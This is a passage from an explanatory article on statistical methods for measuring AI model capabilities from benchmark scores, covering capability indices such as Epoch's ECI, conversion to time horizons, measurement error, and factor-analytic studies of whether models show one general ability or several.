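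Estimates for the newest and hardest benchmarks are less reliable because almost all models score near the bottom, where the curve is flat. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

The error bars in the study's charts show how sharply the fit worsens around each capability estimate. Each bar ends where moving that model's capability away from its best value has raised the loss by 5%. That threshold isn't based on chance variation in the scores, so the bars are not confidence intervals and don't show how often they would contain the true value. Under the usual assumptions of independent errors of equal size, a 95% confidence interval for one of 253 parameters fitted to 1,324 scores would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%, with all the other parameters refitted.

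### How well one number fits

The fitted model explains 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. That is good for a method that describes each AI model by a single number, but the error is larger than many of the gaps between leading AI models on a given benchmark. The fit also varies between benchmarks. The average R² (the share of variance explained) is 0.81 for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and falls to 0.71 if those with 26 to 40 scores are included.

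Some of the prediction errors vary by domain. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than expected from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. Adding a second number per model could capture part of this pattern.

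They also checked whether developers had tuned models to popular benchmarks. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher when based on benchmarks that leading developers report than when based on benchmarks they do not report. That gap is about a fifth of a year's progress at the estimated rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large, so the result does not show whether such tuning occurred.

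The choice of benchmarks also affects the result, because each counts as one unit however many questions it contains. Splitting MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions into two benchmarks would double its influence without adding any new answers. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and note that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

### From capability to working time

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself. Ho and colleagues translate it into a time horizon, measured in skilled-human working time. METR, a research organization, had measured horizons for a set of models on software tasks. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of these models, and kept the rest to check it. The result, with an R² of 0.85, is

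time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

No single benchmark with plenty of data did as well. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified gave a negative value, which means predicting the average horizon for every model would have been more accurate. This is surprising, since METR's tasks also involve software.

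For GPT-5, the exponent is 3.69 × 2.65 − 4.58 = 5.20, which gives a predicted 181 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) lists a measured value of 214 minutes. In March 2026, METR issued a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so the corrected figure could be as low as 171 minutes. The prediction is close, but small errors in capability become large errors in time. If GPT-5's capability were 2.55 or 2.75, the formula would give 125 or 262 minutes.

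### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same approach to regularly updated data in its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, which Epoch AI describes as combining 41 benchmarks. The current version adds Bayesian modeling, which Epoch AI uses to express the uncertainty of the results. To get convenient numbers, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150:

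ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

Ho and colleagues put the June and October 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and 1.97, so one of their units equals about 24 or 29 ECI points, depending on which version is used for the conversion. Their formula for time horizons implies that a horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or 4.5 to 5.5 points. This agrees with Epoch AI's statement that a 5-point gain roughly matched one doubling when the index was launched. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so a model with an ECI of 150 is not 15% more capable than one with 130.

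Differences of a few points between models are often uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives these values for models released in 2025:

| Model | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 150.0 | none, as a reference point |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 146.6–152.6 |
| o3-pro | 148.8 | 146.9–153.7 |
| Grok 4 | 147.4 | 144.6–150.0 |
| o3 (high) | 146.8 | 143.9–148.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.4 | 143.1–148.9 |

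All the ranges overlap, so the order within this group is uncertain. The leading models have since scored well above it. Epoch AI's page on GPT-6 Astra listed a score of 167 in September 2026.

An independent refit, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, produced different values, largely because of technical choices. It includes human test-takers, uses different benchmarks and treats each reasoning setting of a model as a separate test-taker, whereas Epoch takes a model's best score on each benchmark. Taking the best score favors models tested at many settings, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck. The reference point is also unclear. A comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns 150 to GPT-5 at its medium setting, while the table above assigns it to GPT-5 at its high setting.

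### Carrying the error into later calculations

Researchers often use capability estimates as inputs to other analyses, and errors in the estimates carry over into the results. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, used such estimates to measure how fast the price of AI fell at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a scale similar to Epoch's to 4,605 scores for 782 models, then estimated how posted prices varied with capability and over time. The standard errors of the capability estimates ranged from 0.03 to 3.3, with a median of 0.135. They were smallest for the strongest models because these had been tested on more benchmarks.

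Zhu dealt with these errors in several ways. The simplest was to ignore them and treat each estimate as exact. Another, regression calibration, pulls each estimate towards the average for models that entered the market at the same time. It keeps only a fraction λ of the model's distance from that average:

λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here, s is the model's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average, which Zhu put at 0.275. An estimate of one unit above average shrinks to 0.94 units above if the standard error is 0.135, but to 0.22 units if it is 1.

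Zhu's preregistered method was to draw 20 plausible capability values for each model from the range its scores allow, run the whole analysis on each set of draws, and combine the results. The final interval therefore includes the uncertainty about each model's capability. But Zhu drew the values without using the prices, which weakens the estimated link between capability and price to about 0.61 of its strength under the simple method.

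The choice of method had a large effect on the estimated annual fall in price. So did the removal of six of the ten anchor benchmarks, which link older models to newer ones:

| Treatment of error | All ten anchors | Six anchors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 59% | 32% |
| Regression calibration | 53% | 30% |
| Plausible values | 40% | 29% |

Zhu removed the six benchmarks because they behaved differently for models released in different years, a possible sign of contamination. The models' ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.998), but the distances between them did. With all ten anchors, every 95% interval for the price trend excluded zero, but without the six, only the interval that ignored measurement error did. Zhu does not claim to know whether the six should be kept or removed, and the audit cannot prove that they were contaminated.

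### Are equal steps equal gains?

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The objection is that capability has no natural unit, so test scores can rank models but can't measure how much more capable one is than another.

Four of the models rated by Ho and colleagues illustrate the problem. Claude 2.0 has a capability of 1.40 and GPT-4o 1.77, while o1 has 2.28 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Both steps are 0.37 units. Now suppose that we replace every capability C with e^C, and rewrite the score formula so that it takes the logarithm of the new number first. Every predicted score stays exactly the same, so no benchmark result could favor one scale over the other. But the steps are no longer equal:

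| Scale | Claude 2.0 to GPT-4o | o1 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability C | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| e^C | 1.8 | 4.4 |
| Time horizon predicted from C | 5 minutes | 135 minutes |

One reply is that a step on the original scale does have a fixed meaning. On a benchmark with slope α, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by e^α, whatever the model's starting capability. Chess ratings similarly describe odds of winning. However, the multiplier differs between benchmarks, and it is constant only if scores follow the logistic curve.

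Ho and colleagues tested a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% as an alternative to the logistic curve, and it fitted about equally well (an R² of 0.868, against 0.864 for the logistic curve). With the logistic curve, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as much added capability as going from 50% to 60%, whereas with the straight line both take the same amount. More overlapping results might eventually show which curve fits better, because a single scale has to suit all the benchmarks at once, but the data so far do not.

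Another reply is to tie the scale to something that has a unit, such as hours of human work. This makes the numbers easier to interpret, but one must still decide how to compare gains. Both steps in the table multiply the predicted time horizon by 3.9, so they are equal if doublings matter but very unequal if added hours matter. Epoch AI cautions that other things people care about may not be linear in the ECI.

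The objection applies to claims that progress has doubled in speed, or that one release was a bigger advance than another, unless they specify the scale. Rankings are not affected, and Zhu's removal of six anchors shows that they can stay stable even when the distances change.

The choice of scale also affects forecasts. A straight line through GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025) on the original scale reaches a capability of 3.70 around the start of 2028. On the e^C scale, a straight line through the same two models reaches that level in mid-2032. Forecasters can choose between the scales by checking which one has given a straighter trend in past data. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, lies 0.09 units below the first line and 0.18 below the second. This slightly favors the original scale, but one model is far too little evidence to decide between them.

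## Many models on many benchmarks: how many abilities the scores show

A capability index gives each model one number and treats any score differences it doesn't predict as error. Some of that error may reflect separate abilities, such as coding better than the model's overall level would suggest. Researchers look for these abilities in the correlations between benchmarks across many models. The approach goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed a single general factor to explain this.

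The main method is exploratory factor analysis, in which the researcher does not specify beforehand which benchmarks measure which ability. Testing a prespecified structure requires a different method.

### From correlations to a factor

The researcher first standardizes each benchmark's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then calculates the correlation between every pair of benchmarks. Suppose there are three benchmarks, in coding, mathematics and science, and every pair has a correlation of 0.7.

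The next step, extraction, explains these correlations by a few unobserved factors. With a single factor F, each standardized score is

score = λF + u

Here λ is the benchmark's loading and u is the part of the score unique to that benchmark, which combines chance with any skill the other benchmarks don't test. If the unique parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. All three loadings are equal in this example, so λ² = 0.7 and λ = 0.84. The factor explains 70% of the variance in each benchmark's scores, and the other 30% is unique to that benchmark.

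Real correlations never fit this exactly, so software searches for the loadings that fit best. Maximum likelihood chooses the loadings that make the observed correlations most probable. Another common method, principal axis factoring, alternates between estimating how much variance each benchmark shares with the others and recalculating the loadings, until the values barely change.

### Factors and principal components

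Principal component analysis starts from the same correlations but requires no assumptions about unobserved abilities. The first principal component is the weighted sum of scores with the largest variance, given that the squared weights add up to 1. The second has the largest variance among such sums that are uncorrelated with the first.

In the example, the first component weights the three benchmarks equally. Its variance, called an eigenvalue, is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4. The total variance of the three standardized scores is 3, so the component accounts for 80% of it, compared with 70% for the factor. The component's share is 10 points higher because, unlike the factor, it includes the unique parts of the scores. This gap narrows as benchmarks are added. With 30 benchmarks that all correlate at 0.7, the first component would account for 71% of the variance.

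The two percentages are easy to confuse, and some researchers use a third. In *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024) tested 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks and reported that the first principal component explains 75% of the variance and the first factor explains 93%. A factor cannot explain more of the total variance than the first principal component of the same correlations, so the 93% must be a share of something else. It is probably a share of the variance that the factors explain together, since the percentages for the first two factors add up to exactly 100%. By that measure, the single factor in the three-benchmark example would explain 100%.

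### How many factors to keep

Any table of scores yields as many components as it has benchmarks, and most of them describe noise. An old rule is to keep only the components with an eigenvalue above 1, which carry more variance than a single benchmark. The example has eigenvalues of 2.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the rule keeps one component.

The rule works badly in small samples, because chance alone produces large eigenvalues. In a table of random numbers with 29 models and 27 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue would average about 3.5, and about ten of the 27 would exceed 1. With 156 models and 10 benchmarks, the first eigenvalue expected by chance would be only about 1.5. Parallel analysis corrects for chance by generating many random tables of the same shape as the real one and keeping only the components that explain more variance than their counterparts in the random tables.

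A factor can pass this test and still be unimportant. Holm and colleagues also analyzed 2,859 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Chance correlations are tiny in a sample that large, so parallel analysis kept a second factor even though it explained just 3% of the variance.

### Rotation and naming

When there is more than one factor, different sets of loadings fit the data equally well. Suppose that we have two coding benchmarks and two mathematics benchmarks. The correlation is 0.65 within each domain and 0.33 between domains. Both of these descriptions reproduce every correlation:

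| | General factor | Coding-versus-mathematics factor | or | Coding ability | Mathematical ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding benchmarks | 0.70 | 0.40 | | 0.81 | 0 |
| Mathematics benchmarks | 0.70 | −0.40 | | 0 | 0.81 |

On the left, the models differ in one general ability, and a second, uncorrelated factor separates those that are relatively better at code from those that are relatively better at mathematics. On the right, there are two abilities with a correlation of 0.51 and no general factor. Rotation converts one description into the other. Researchers usually rotate towards the pattern on the right, in which each benchmark loads on as few factors as possible, because it is easier to interpret. An oblique rotation allows the factors to correlate, as here, while an orthogonal rotation keeps them uncorrelated.

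Benchmark scores therefore cannot show whether models have a general ability or several related ones. They can show whether one number is enough to describe the models, and in this example it is not. But the usual form of parallel analysis would report a single factor here, although the data contain two distinct abilities. The eigenvalues are 2.31, 0.99, 0.35 and 0.35, and the method keeps a second component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the value expected from random data, which is slightly above 1. Distinct abilities are particularly easy to miss when they are correlated and each has only a couple of benchmarks.

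The last step is to name each factor. The researcher looks at which benchmarks load most strongly on it and decides, as a matter of judgment, what they have in common.

### Early studies: three factors, or one large component

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied these steps to 29 models and 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language tests. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors by the Hull method, which weighs fit against the number of factors, then extracted them by maximum likelihood and rotated them obliquely. The factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, for a total of 82% (the individual figures are rounded).

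To help name the factors, the first author had labeled each task with the main ability it seemed to require. Tasks such as summarizing news articles loaded on a factor the researchers called comprehension. Four tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text formed a language modeling factor, and mathematics problems and pattern puzzles loaded on a reasoning factor. Some tasks did not fit these names well. A test of whether models repeat common misconceptions had a reasoning loading of 1.03, while two tests of deductive reasoning had loadings of only 0.40 and 0.28.

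Burnell and colleagues conclude that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic", but the statistical fit was poor. The comparative fit index, a standard measure, was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. A second, Bayesian analysis found largely the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models, and a few of these have an outsized influence. On the reasoning factor, two closely related OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, scored 3.1 and 3.6 standard deviations above average, and the next best model scored 1.0. Those two models account for 78% of the sum of the squared published scores on that factor. A single small model accounts for 56% on the language modeling factor. The reasoning factor may therefore largely describe how two models differed from the other 27.

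The same data are also compatible with a strong general factor. When 27 tasks have an average correlation of 0.56, their plain average accounts for (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27, or 58%, of the variance, and the first principal component must account for at least as much. Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which spread this shared variance over three correlated abilities.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used principal components, mainly for prediction. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that a developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together,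 the three explained about 97% of the variance.

Scaling laws are formulas that relate a model's performance to the computing power used to train it. Ruan and colleagues found that, within a family, the first component S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

S = θ log C + ν

The fit was close, with an R² above 0.9, but each family has its own θ and ν, because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. Ruan and colleagues therefore predicted performance on other tasks from the components, without using compute:

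success rate = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

Here σ is the logistic curve, and the weights β and the constant α are fitted separately for each task. This is called an observational scaling law because it uses existing models and requires no new training.

To test the formula, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to 47 weaker models, which had used no more compute than Llama-2 7B, and predicted the results of 30 stronger ones. Four of the tasks had a reputation for "emergence", meaning performance seemed to jump suddenly at a certain scale. Using the components, they predicted these jumps much more accurately than they could using compute. For the two arithmetic tasks among the four, they made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of its usual value and removing a mathematics benchmark from the inputs. They published their formulas in May 2024, checked them four months later against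 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and report that these predictions were also accurate.

They made similar predictions for agent benchmarks, on which a model acts over many steps. The formula, fitted to weaker models, closely predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2. This evidence is weaker because on one of the two benchmarks, GPT-4 was the only strong model available to test the prediction.

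Predictions were generally better with three components than with more or fewer, although the second and third together account for only about 17% of the variance. A component can therefore account for little of the variance and still contain useful information about a particular domain. For example, programming had a large weight in the fitted formula for both agent benchmarks.

### Later studies: a dominant factor and a hint of a second

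Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies principal component analysis to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, using benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half of the variance. Its largest weights were all positive and of similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

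The second component was, by parallel analysis, "borderline significant". Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What models do | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research mathematics | −0.26 |
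| VPCT | Reasoning about images | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Understanding videos | −0.35 |

A model scores high on this component if it is better at long tasks than at vision and advanced mathematics, relative to its general level. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". The five lowest all came from OpenAI and included both GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, so this component has little to do with general capability.

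The pattern fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. It also matches the prediction errors that Ho and colleagues found for Claude models, but both analyses rely on Epoch AI's data, so they are not independent. Epoch also filled in many missing scores, estimating each from the five most similar models. These estimates contain less independent noise than real scores, which can make patterns look stronger than they are.

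Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single factor in a larger sample, using scores from the company Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They used principal axis factoring, and parallel analysis supported one factor. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading, 0.94, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, had the lowest, 0.77. The factor explains 75% of the variance across the ten benchmarks, which is the average of their squared loadings. It explains 89% of the variance in GPQA Diamond scores but only 59% for Humanity's Last Exam, and the remaining 41% could reflect abilities that the other benchmarks do not test.

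### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Data | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | Factor analysis with rotation | Three factors, with 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 models, 8 benchmarks | Principal components | First component nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Models with at least 8 scores, benchmarks since 2023 | Principal components | First component about 50%, second borderline |
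| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |

The disagreement comes partly from the data and partly from the methods. A first principal component captures as much shared variance as possible, while rotation spreads it across several factors.

One cause is the choice of tasks, since a factor can appear only if several benchmarks measure it. If a collection has just one vision benchmark, any visual ability becomes part of that benchmark's unique variance, and the analysis cannot separate it from chance. Burnell and colleagues found a language modeling factor because HELM includes several tests of text prediction. Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks, including several on coding and science but none devoted to vision, so they could not have found a visual factor. Epoch AI's data include benchmarks for images, video and computer use,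 and these have most of the largest weights on the second component.

Small samples are another cause. With 29 models, an observed correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.77, compared with about 0.44 to 0.66 with 156 models. Burnell and colleagues estimated 351 correlations from their 29 models, so some of the differences between correlations that shaped their three factors could be due to chance. Models from the same developer also tend to resemble one another, which makes the effective sample even smaller.

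The most serious problem is the mixing of weak and strong models. A correlation depends on how widely the models differ in ability, and it falls when the range is restricted to models of similar strength. If the relation is linear and scores scatter equally around the line at all levels, the new correlation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full sample, and u is the standard deviation of ability in the restricted group divided by the standard deviation in the full sample. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, and we keep only the leading models, whose abilities are 30% as spread out (u = 0.3). The numerator is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and the denominator is √(1 − 0.81 + 0.81 × 0.09) = 0.51, so the correlation drops to 0.53.

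The variance the factor explains is the square of the loading, so it falls further, from 81% to 28%. The correlation between two such benchmarks also falls, from 0.81 to 0.28. Each benchmark still reflects the same general ability, but the models now differ so little in it that most of the variance in scores comes from what is unique to each benchmark.

A wide range of models can also produce a general factor when there is no common ability. For example, coding and vision might be unrelated among models of the same generation, but both might improve with every generation. If the differences between generations account for four-fifths of the variance in each skill, the overall correlation is 0.8. Model size could have the same effect, and researchers have to test that rival explanation separately.

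Actual benchmark data show signs of this. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations between benchmarks in its collection and found a median of 0.73. The median was only a little higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding (0.79), than for those in different categories (0.68). But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks will tend to agree when they cover models with a wide range of release dates. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way. In its newsletter, Epoch AI adds that this helps explain some high correlations for METR's time horizons and FrontierMath, even though current models differ on them.

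A narrower range of models may also partly explain why Epoch AI's first component carries only about half of the variance, since restricting the data to recent benchmarks leaves out many older and weaker models. The published shares of variance aren't enough to tell how large this effect is, because the studies also differ in their benchmarks and in how many scores were missing.

### What a general factor implies about separate domains

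A general factor can roughly predict a model's score on a benchmark it has not been tested on. If the factor explains 75% of a benchmark's variance, 25% remains unexplained even when the model's general level is known exactly. The typical error is then the square root of 0.25, or half, of the standard deviation of models' scores. If that standard deviation is 20 points, the typical error is 10 points, which is often too large to show which of two leading models is better at coding.

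Domains can also improve at different speeds even when their scores share a general factor. Factor analysis doesn't show this difference because standardizing the scores first removes the size of each benchmark's gains. In the invented table of models A to D, coding gained almost three times as many points as vision, but a factor analysis would still find one strong factor because the two sets of scores were almost perfectly correlated.

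Whether progress in one domain will bring progress in another depends on why the factor exists. Epoch AI's essay on Claudiness describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But if a developer stopped investing in mathematics, for example, its models would keep improving at it only in the deep world.

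According to the essay, the second component is slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, though such training could still improve other skills. Until this is settled, a forecast for one domain should use scores from that domain where there are enough. A forecast based on the general factor assumes that developers will keep dividing their efforts roughly as they have so far.

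Epoch AI suggests testing the two views with an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data, to see whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Haznitrama and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale, giving ten models three tests adapted from neuropsychology. The models' average scores on these tests correlated strongly with their averages on standard benchmarks (0.86), but scores on one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at only 0.09. With ten models, the 95% confidence interval for that figure runs from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the puzzles may be unrelated to general capability or fairly closely related to it.

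## Stated structures put to the test: domains, model size and model families

Exploratory factor analysis finds factors in any table of scores, and the researcher names them afterwards. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first states which benchmarks or items load on which factors, then works out the correlations this structure implies and compares them with the observed ones. This comparison can show that the stated structure is wrong.

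### From a structure to its implied correlations

The earlier example had two coding and two mathematics benchmarks, with correlations of 0.65 within a domain and 0.33 between domains. An analyst who believes the two abilities are unrelated gives each domain its own factor and fixes the correlation between the factors at zero. This structure implies zero correlation between coding and mathematics benchmarks, so it is off by 0.33 for four of the six pairs. A single factor with equal loadings implies the same correlation for every pair. The closest value is 0.44, which is too low within domains and too high between them.

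Allowing the two factors to correlate removes the problem. Loadings of 0.806 and a factor correlation of 0.51 imply correlations of 0.806² = 0.65 within a domain and 0.806 × 0.51 × 0.806 = 0.33 between domains.

A bifactor model produces the same correlations differently. Each benchmark loads on a general factor and on a factor for its own domain, and the factors are uncorrelated. If the general factor explains 33% of each benchmark's variance and the domain factor explains 32%, two benchmarks from the same domain correlate at 0.33 + 0.32 = 0.65, and two from different domains correlate at 0.33.

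In a hierarchical model, the general factor affects benchmarks only through the domain factors. With two or three domains, this model normally fits exactly as well as one with correlated domain factors. With six domains, only six loadings on the general factor must account for 15 correlations between domains, so the data can contradict the model.

All of these structures are special cases of one formula for the implied covariances:

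Σ = ΛΨΛᵀ + Θ

Λ contains the loadings, with zeros where the analyst allows no loading. Ψ contains the correlations between factors, and Θ contains the variance unique to each benchmark or item. Software estimates the values the analyst left free by making Σ as close as possible to the observed covariances.

### Measures of fit

The remaining gap gives a statistic called χ². If the structure is correct, χ² should be close to the degrees of freedom (df), which are the number of observed correlations minus the number of free parameters. Two common measures build on the excess. With n models in the sample, they are

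RMSEA = √((χ² − df) / (df × (n − 1)))

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures a structure's misfit per degree of freedom, and by convention should be at most about 0.06. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the structure with a baseline in which nothing correlates. The baseline scores 0, and a score of 0.95 or more counts as good. The three factors of Burnell and colleagues scored 0.70.

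A structure with more free parameters can fit better merely because it is more flexible. Analysts can guard against this by predicting data they left out of the fit, or by checking whether the structure fits almost as well when its labels are meaningless.

### Six structures on one leaderboard

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied both safeguards to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leaderboard's six benchmarks test broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA), mathematics (MATH Level 5), varied hard puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH), reasoning from scattered information (MuSR) and following instructions (IFEval). The analysis used individual questions, and every structure except the single-factor one had a factor for each benchmark.

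The benchmarks contain over 20,000 questions, too many to fit at once. Hardy and colleagues therefore drew a small random set of questions from each benchmark, fitted all six structures, and repeated this 400 times. Each time, they also shuffled the questions between benchmarks and refitted the structures. The last column below is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing. It is the chance that a fitted structure rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

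| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | CFI, shuffled labels | AUC on held-out answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 0.090 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | 0.059 | 0.76 | same | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Correlated factors | 0.054 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | 0.043 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The data clearly reject independent factors, the structure a reader assumes when treating each benchmark as a separate ability. Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor model, which fits relatively well and predicts well. The correlated bifactor model, which also lets the benchmark factors correlate with one another, fits better still, but they treat it as a check on how far flexibility alone can improve the fit.

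None of the six structures fits well by every measure. Five pass the RMSEA threshold, but none reaches a CFI of even 0.90. RMSEA is lenient here because individual questions correlate only weakly. The published figures imply that even a statistical model assuming no correlations would have an RMSEA of only about 0.12. Hardy and colleagues argue that the usual thresholds come from much smaller studies and may not apply at this scale. But they also found that all six structures underestimate how strongly questions from different benchmarks are related. Some pairs of questions remain correlated after accounting for the factors, perhaps because AI models have similar tendencies, such as in how they format answers.

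The bifactor model's CFI is 0.083 higher than the single-factor model's when questions have their true benchmark labels, and still 0.037 higher when the labels are randomly shuffled. Nearly half of the advantage therefore does not depend on which benchmark a question belongs to.

Held-out prediction is less informative than it appears. Independent factors predict as well as the bifactor model, probably because a model's answers to some mathematics questions are enough to predict its answers to others. The low figure for correlated factors is also suspicious. That structure adds only 15 correlations to the independent one, which should not cause serious overfitting with thousands of models. The software may have estimated or scored these factors poorly.

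The general factor therefore has good support as a summary of this leaderboard, but there is weaker evidence that the bifactor model is the true structure. In human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate the general factor and absorb leftover correlations between items. Hardy and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models.

### Where the variation in scores comes from

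Generalizability theory, another method from educational testing, divides the variance of scores among its sources. Hardy and colleagues classified every score by benchmark, model architecture, contributor and deployment type. Deployment type covers tuning and numerical precision. The contributor category combines the account that submitted the model with whether the model and its base were still available.

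| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 43.1% |
| Contributor | 8.6% |
| Architecture | 4.2% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% |
| Interactions between these | 27.3% |
| Residual | 15.0% |

The benchmark share mostly reflects difficulty. On average, models answered 49% of BBH questions correctly and 12% of MATH questions. Differences in difficulty don't affect rankings if all models take the same tests, but interactions do. For example, the interaction between benchmark and deployment type accounts for 4.9% and means that a given kind of tuning helps more on some benchmarks than on others.

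From such shares, one can calculate how reliable a ranking would be with more or fewer benchmarks. The formula for the average of k benchmarks is

reliability = stable variance / (stable variance + unstable variance / k)

The stable part (27.2%) consists of contributor, architecture, deployment type and the interactions among them. The unstable part (29.8%) consists of the interactions that involve the benchmark, plus the residual. A ranking of these groups of models would therefore have a reliability of 0.48 with one benchmark and 0.85 with six. These reliabilities assume that the benchmarks are a random sample of possible ones, which they are not.

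Hardy and colleagues emphasize that the contributor explains more of the variation than the architecture. That order held under finer and coarser groupings of the models, but a Bayesian version of the analysis gave 95% intervals of 3–13% for contributor and 2–10% for architecture, which overlap heavily. The benchmark share is even less certain, at 25–79%, because there are only six benchmarks. The contributor share also combines the effects of training data, computing budgets, skill and anything else that distinguishes one account's models from another's.

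### How steadily scores rise with size

The same approach can test whether larger models do better by a consistent amount. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Hardy and colleagues fitted an average slope β for the rise in score with each tenfold increase in size, and let the slope vary between benchmarks, contributors, architectures and deployment types. The reliability of the average slope is

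R = β² / (β² + variance of the slopes)

For raw scores, R was 0.53, so the slopes' standard deviation is 94% of their average. If the slopes are normally distributed, about one in seven is negative, which means larger models do worse in those settings.

For the general factor of the bifactor model, R was 0.97, compared with 0.53 for raw scores, but Hardy and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. The raw-score slope can vary between benchmarks, while the general factor has one slope for all of them. If we remove every component of slope variation that involves the benchmark, the raw-score figure rises to about 0.70. The 0.97 also reflects a different kind of variance, because it is based on how much the slope changed between random draws of questions. It shows that the link between size and the general factor does not depend on a particular set of questions,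 which is a narrower claim than stability across the whole leaderboard.

Model size had little effect on most benchmarks once the general factor was taken into account, except on MMLU-Pro, perhaps because larger models store more facts. Tuning had a large effect on IFEval. Models with a chat template, a fixed format for conversations, scored 1.82 units higher on the IFEval factor and 1.03 units lower on the MuSR factor. The IFEval effect was very stable (R = 0.99), and the MuSR effect was much less so (R = 0.47). A rise in a benchmark score can therefore come from general ability or from training aimed at one kind of task. However, these are associations, and the contributors who used chat templates may have differed in other ways.

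### What happened at the top of the ranking

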